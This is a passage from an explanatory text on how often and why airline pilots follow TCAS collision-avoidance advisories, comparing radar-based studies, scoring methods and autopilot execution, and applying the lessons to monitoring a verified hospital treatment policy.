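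*What's going on up there?* (Drozdowski and Michalski, 2020), a EUROCONTROL study, used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. TCAS transmits every advisory to the ground, so the study did not depend on pilots' reports. It counted one advisory for every 6,567 flight hours. About two thirds of the first advisories were "level off", which TCAS often issues when an aircraft climbs or descends quickly towards its assigned height while another flies 1,000 feet beyond that height.

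The analysis excluded advisories that lasted less than 8 seconds, because the pilot might not have had time to respond. It scored the remaining first advisories, nearly 1,200 in all, by the aircraft's vertical speed after 8 seconds. For a "climb" advisory, climbing at between 1,201 and 2,200 feet per minute counted as following it, a faster climb as excessive, a slower climb as not following it, and any descent as the opposite response. Pilots followed 38% of advisories, did not follow 24%, flew in the opposite direction in 34% of cases, and responded excessively in 4%.

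The figure for opposite responses is misleading. Suppose an aircraft is climbing at 2,000 feet per minute when TCAS issues "level off". The pilot reacts after 5 seconds and slows the climb at a quarter of g, as the standard requires. Three seconds after the pilot reacts, the aircraft is still climbing at about 550 feet per minute. For this advisory, any climb above 500 feet per minute counts as opposite, so the scoring puts a response that meets the standard in the most dangerous category.

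Michalski and Drozdowski (2022), in *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs, TCAS mode selection*, added a second scoring method after criticism from experts and called the original Method A. The new one, Method B, compares the aircraft's speed with the speed a standard pilot could have reached by then, with a tolerance of 300 feet per minute. It counts a response as opposite only if the pilot changed speed in the wrong direction.

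| Response to first advisories | Method A, 8 seconds | Method A, 12 seconds | Method B, 8 seconds | Method B, 12 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed | 38% | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| Too weak or none | 24% | 16% | 40% | 34% |
| Opposite | 34% | 18% | 1% | 1% |
| Excessive | 4% | 11% | 4% | 11% |

The figures for Method A come from the first edition of the study, which later editions changed only slightly. The 12-second columns include only advisories that lasted at least 12 seconds. *Assessment of Pilot Compliance with TCAS RA Using Radar Data*, a summary of the study, leaves open which method is better and suggests that recordings from the aircraft may be needed to decide. Method B's count of opposite responses, though, is clearly closer to the ordinary meaning of "opposite". Under Method B, only one pilot changed speed in the wrong direction among 759 "level off" advisories.

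Both methods show that pilots respond poorly to "climb" and "descend" advisories, which usually require more of them. After 8 seconds, Method B classed 31% of responses as correct, 39% as weak and 23% as no response. Responses were worst among aircraft in level flight. Of the 38 that received either advisory, only two followed it correctly and 24 did not respond.

More time helped mainly with "level off" advisories. Under Method A, among advisories that lasted at least 16 seconds, pilots had followed 64% of "level off" advisories by the 16-second mark, but only 21% of "descend" advisories. Under Method B, most pilots kept to their first reaction. Of the 35 who had not responded to "climb" after 8 seconds, none had begun to climb as instructed by 12 seconds, though the advisory had ended for 13 of them.

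TCAS may also change an advisory during an encounter, usually to weaken it because the aircraft are already far enough apart. Pilots followed 48% of second advisories. Almost a fifth of all second advisories strengthened or reversed the first because the danger had grown, and about half the time pilots did not follow these or flew the opposite way. This is worrying, but it rests on only about 30 cases.

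### Why the study could not measure the effect on safety

Radar data are too coarse to time a response exactly. The stations update every few seconds and the advisories arrive without a time stamp, so a response timed at 8 seconds may have taken up to 11. The software that displays aircraft to controllers also smooths their tracks, which can distort vertical speeds. Airlines have better data from flight recorders but rarely share them.

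The larger difficulty is that nobody knows how close the aircraft would have come without the advisory. Michalski and Drozdowski compared how far apart vertically the aircraft were at their closest point, in encounters where a pilot got a single advisory and the aircraft passed fairly near each other. For "descend", the average was 407 feet when the pilot followed the advisory (4 encounters), 295 feet when the response was too weak (12 encounters) and 60 feet when the pilot responded in the opposite direction (2 encounters). For "climb", only one pilot in the comparison had followed the advisory.

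For "level off" in a climb, the order was reversed, with an average of 615 feet after correct responses and 872 feet after opposite ones. This does not mean that disobedience is safer, because the aircraft were often going to stop 1,000 feet apart anyway, and a pilot who carried on to the assigned height before levelling off counted as responding in the opposite direction. The study's summary says that the distances confirm the safety benefit of compliance. Compliance very likely does improve safety, since the advisories work by increasing vertical distance, but these few encounters add little support.

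### American estimates and newer data

In *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, Londner and Moss (2017) analysed 80,955 "climb" and "descend" advisories that 20 US radars recorded between 2008 and 2016. Pilots responded to 56% of them, or 62% excluding landings on parallel runways, where aircraft routinely fly close together. An earlier US study had found response rates of 41% for "climb" and 59% for "descend".

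These figures are much higher than the 31% in Europe, mainly because Londner and Moss used a looser criterion. They counted a response if the aircraft reached 400 feet per minute in the right direction within 15 seconds. If weak and excessive responses also count in the European data, the figure for "climb" and "descend" rises to 73%. Similarly, if a hospital announced that its doctors follow the policy "in 60% of cases", the number would mean little without the rule for counting.

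Pilots' responses depended heavily on the circumstances. When an advisory required pilots to reverse their vertical direction, only 29% responded, and on parallel approaches only 7% did. A missing response does not always imply danger. Londner and Moss cite an analysis in which half of US advisories came when the aircraft were already safely separated by 500 feet. They also note that US rules let pilots disregard an advisory if they can definitely see the other aircraft and keep clear of it.

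No newer study of this size seems to have appeared. The 2022 edition of the European study added data on TCAS settings, but its compliance figures date from 2021 or earlier. IATA announced that it would add, in 2025, indicators based on Method B to the system through which airlines pool their flight data. Results from that system, if published, could replace the radar estimates with measurements from the aircraft.

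### Why pilots depart from the advice

An earlier survey of pilots examined why they did not follow some advisories, which EUROCONTROL's radar study did not cover. *TCAS RA Survey* summarises 3,800 voluntary responses from 90 countries. The answers suggest that pilots fail to follow about 11% of advisories, a much lower share than the radar data suggest. Pilots who respond late or too weakly may well believe that they complied, so self-reports are a poor measure of compliance. They are more useful for finding out why pilots deliberately ignored an advisory.

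The most common reason, in 45% of cases, was that the pilot could see the other aircraft or was already avoiding it. In 15% the advisory ended before the pilot could respond, and in 11% the aircraft was near the ground. The survey's analysts accepted about 38% of the reasons as possibly legitimate. They did not accept visual contact as a reason, although US rules sometimes do, so whether a decision counts as a violation can depend on the country.

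Relying on sight instead of the advisory has two dangers. According to FlightGlobal, the international pilots' association IFALPA warns that the aircraft the pilots see may not be the one that triggered the advisory. Disregarding an advisory also affects the other crew, whose own advisory depends on both aircraft moving as instructed. In 2011 the pilots of a Finnair Boeing 757 kept another 757 in sight and continued to descend despite a "climb" advisory. The other crew had correctly begun to descend, and TCAS reversed their advisory to a climb.

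Controllers can also give instructions that conflict with TCAS. In 2002, two aircraft collided above Überlingen, Germany, after the pilots of one followed a controller instead of TCAS. In 2011, a Hahn Air crew over Switzerland accepted a controller's clearance to descend during a "climb" advisory and passed an airliner at a distance of 0.6 nautical miles horizontally and less than 50 feet vertically. The investigators found no explanation for the two experienced pilots' decision.

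Surprise probably contributes too, because advisories are rare. They occur once every 6,567 flight hours, so a pilot who flies 700 hours a year gets one about every nine years. The survey found that pilots tend to react better in flight if their training advisories came without warning. Training covered the less common advisories, such as those that require crossing the other aircraft's altitude, only about 30% of the time.

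Pilots may also have information that TCAS lacks. TCAS does not use the height a controller has assigned, so it cannot predict that a climbing aircraft is about to level off. Many in aviation believe that pilots delay their response to "level off" until they reach that height, and Michalski and Drozdowski think this may explain some late responses. The pilot is often right, but the other aircraft may have left its assigned height, and the pilot cannot be sure whether it has in the few seconds available.

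### Training, feedback and better pilot models

Evidence-based training programmes recommend that pilots practise responding to advisories at least once every three years, according to *Safe Handling of TCAS Alerts*, an article in Airbus's safety magazine, *Safety First*. IATA and EUROCONTROL also advise airlines to use flight recorder data to compare the crew's response to every advisory with the required one and, where necessary, to go through an animation of the flight with the crew. They want these conversations to be a chance to learn. If a crew has not filed a report, a designated person contacts them first and keeps their identity confidential. These measures are sensible, but neither organisation gives figures on how much the measures improve later responses.

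Monitoring has also led to changes in the system. An older version of TCAS announced "adjust vertical speed, adjust" when pilots had to climb or descend more slowly, and some pilots increased their vertical speed instead. Version 7.1 replaced the phrase with "level off, level off". The single wrong-way response in 759 suggests that the new wording is clear, although Method B was never applied to the old one. The developers of ACAS X also used records of TCAS advisories to reduce unnecessary ones.

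Designers can also use the data to improve their assumptions about pilots. Londner and Moss simulated almost four million dangerous encounters with several models of pilot response. The estimated risk of a near mid-air collision was lowest when every pilot responded, higher when the simulations used an average response rate, and higher still when the probability of a response depended on the encounter.

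An average response rate understates the risk because pilots respond least often in the encounters where responding helps most. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two kinds of encounter are equally common. Responding prevents 8 collisions per million encounters in the first kind and 2 in the second, and pilots respond in 40% of the first and 90% of the second. Using the average rate of 65%, we would expect advisories to prevent 0.65 · (8 + 2)/2 = 3.25 collisions per million encounters, but they prevent only (0.4 · 8 + 0.9 · 2)/2 = 2.5. The same mistake is possible on a hospital ward if doctors depart from the policy mainly for the sickest patients.

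Londner and Moss suggest using such a model in design too. If "descend" would be slightly safer when followed but pilots are much more likely to follow "climb", "climb" may be the better advisory. This is the adjustment for imperfect adherence described earlier. However, they tested the model only in simulation, and it doesn't cover delays or "level off" advisories.

### Letting the autopilot respond

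Airbus offers a more direct solution, in which the autopilot flies the manoeuvre. The Safety First article explains that the function becomes ready when TCAS first warns of traffic and engages when an advisory follows. It aims for a vertical speed 200 feet per minute inside the required range, to avoid responses that are too weak or too strong. The pilot watches and can take over at any time. A related function slows an aircraft's climb or descent as it nears its assigned height, to prevent "level off" advisories.

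In an analysis of more than 130,000 flights by A350s and A380s, crews left the autopilot on in 91% of advisories. Airbus takes this as evidence that they trust the function. It is good evidence that they accept it, but the article does not compare how accurately the autopilot and pilots flew the advisories, or how far apart the aircraft ended up. The number of advisories was probably small, about 160 if the flights averaged eight hours and advisories were as frequent as in the European data.

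When the article appeared, shortly before May 2022, only slightly more than 30% of A320-family and A330 aircraft in service had the function activated, although many others had the necessary equipment. Pilots therefore still have to practise the manual response for when the function is missing or broken. Automatic execution has a clear advantage for certification, because engineers can test whether an autopilot meets the 5-second assumption. It does not help if the advisory itself is wrong, and a pilot then has to notice the error within seconds to veto it.

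### A monitoring procedure

A hospital that puts a verified policy into service should log the advice automatically, including times when the software was off or had no advice to give. In aviation, the European study found that 122 flights a day operated without working TCAS, which nobody could have learned from its advisories. Each entry should also include the treatment the doctor gave, its timing, the outcome and, if the doctor departed from the advice, the reason, recorded on the spot. Radar showed what pilots did but not why, and the survey relied on memories up to five years old.

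Before looking at any data, the hospital has to define what counts as following the advice. The definition should allow for what a doctor could have done in the time available. If the pharmacy needs 40 minutes to prepare a drug, a check after 30 minutes would class every doctor as disobedient, much as Method A misclassified pilots who levelled off correctly.

The hospital then compares the log with each assumption in the certificate. In aviation, mid-air collisions are too rare to show whether pilots' responses have changed. Katz and colleagues put the rate for jet airliners at about one in 650 million flight hours, so nine million hours would most likely contain none, even if pilots' responses had become much worse. Deaths from sepsis are common enough to count, but changes in behaviour still give an earlier warning. The table applies the hospital's comparison to the verified set of treatments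 A and B, using invented thresholds.

| Assumption | What to watch | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy is in use | Share of eligible patients for whom advice appeared | Below 98% in a month | Repair the software or the routine around it |
| Patients resemble the model | Share with readings outside it | Above 3% in a month | Withhold advice for them and consider extending the model |
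| Doctors give A or B | Share who get something else, with reasons | Above 5% in a quarter, or the same reason three times | Talk to the doctors and recalculate the guarantee with the treatments actually given |
| At least 55% of patients still ill after B survive | Deaths in this group | 45 or fewer survivors among 100 | Suspend B and re-estimate its range |

Outcomes for the last trigger accumulate slowly. B leaves 40% of patients ill, so the hospital must treat about 250 people to observe 100 who remain ill. If the true survival rate is exactly 0.55, the trigger goes off by chance about 3% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 0.45, it goes off only slightly more than half the time. A higher cutoff or more frequent checks would catch more real declines but cause more false alarms. The hospital should settle this trade-off before outcomes come in, when nobody has a reason to explain away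 a bad result.

Comparing patients whose doctors followed the advice with those whose doctors did not cannot replace these checks, because the two groups also differ in ways that influenced the doctors' decisions. The "level off" encounters similarly differed in ways that made opposite responses look safe.

The hospital's response to a trigger depends on the new data. If the lower bound on later survival after B falls from 0.55 to 0.52, B's worst-case value becomes 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.52 ≈ 0.81, and the hospital can rerun the proof and issue a new certificate with a lower guarantee. If the bound falls below 0.50, B no longer meets the threshold of 0.80 and the hospital has to remove it from the set. If doctors keep refusing both treatments for the same reason, such as a side effect, the specification needs revision, because a new proof of the old one would not help. Some events, such as a software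 update, a new drug or a different group of patients, call for re-verification even without new data. Aviation authorities already require extensive analysis before they approve even small changes to TCAS.
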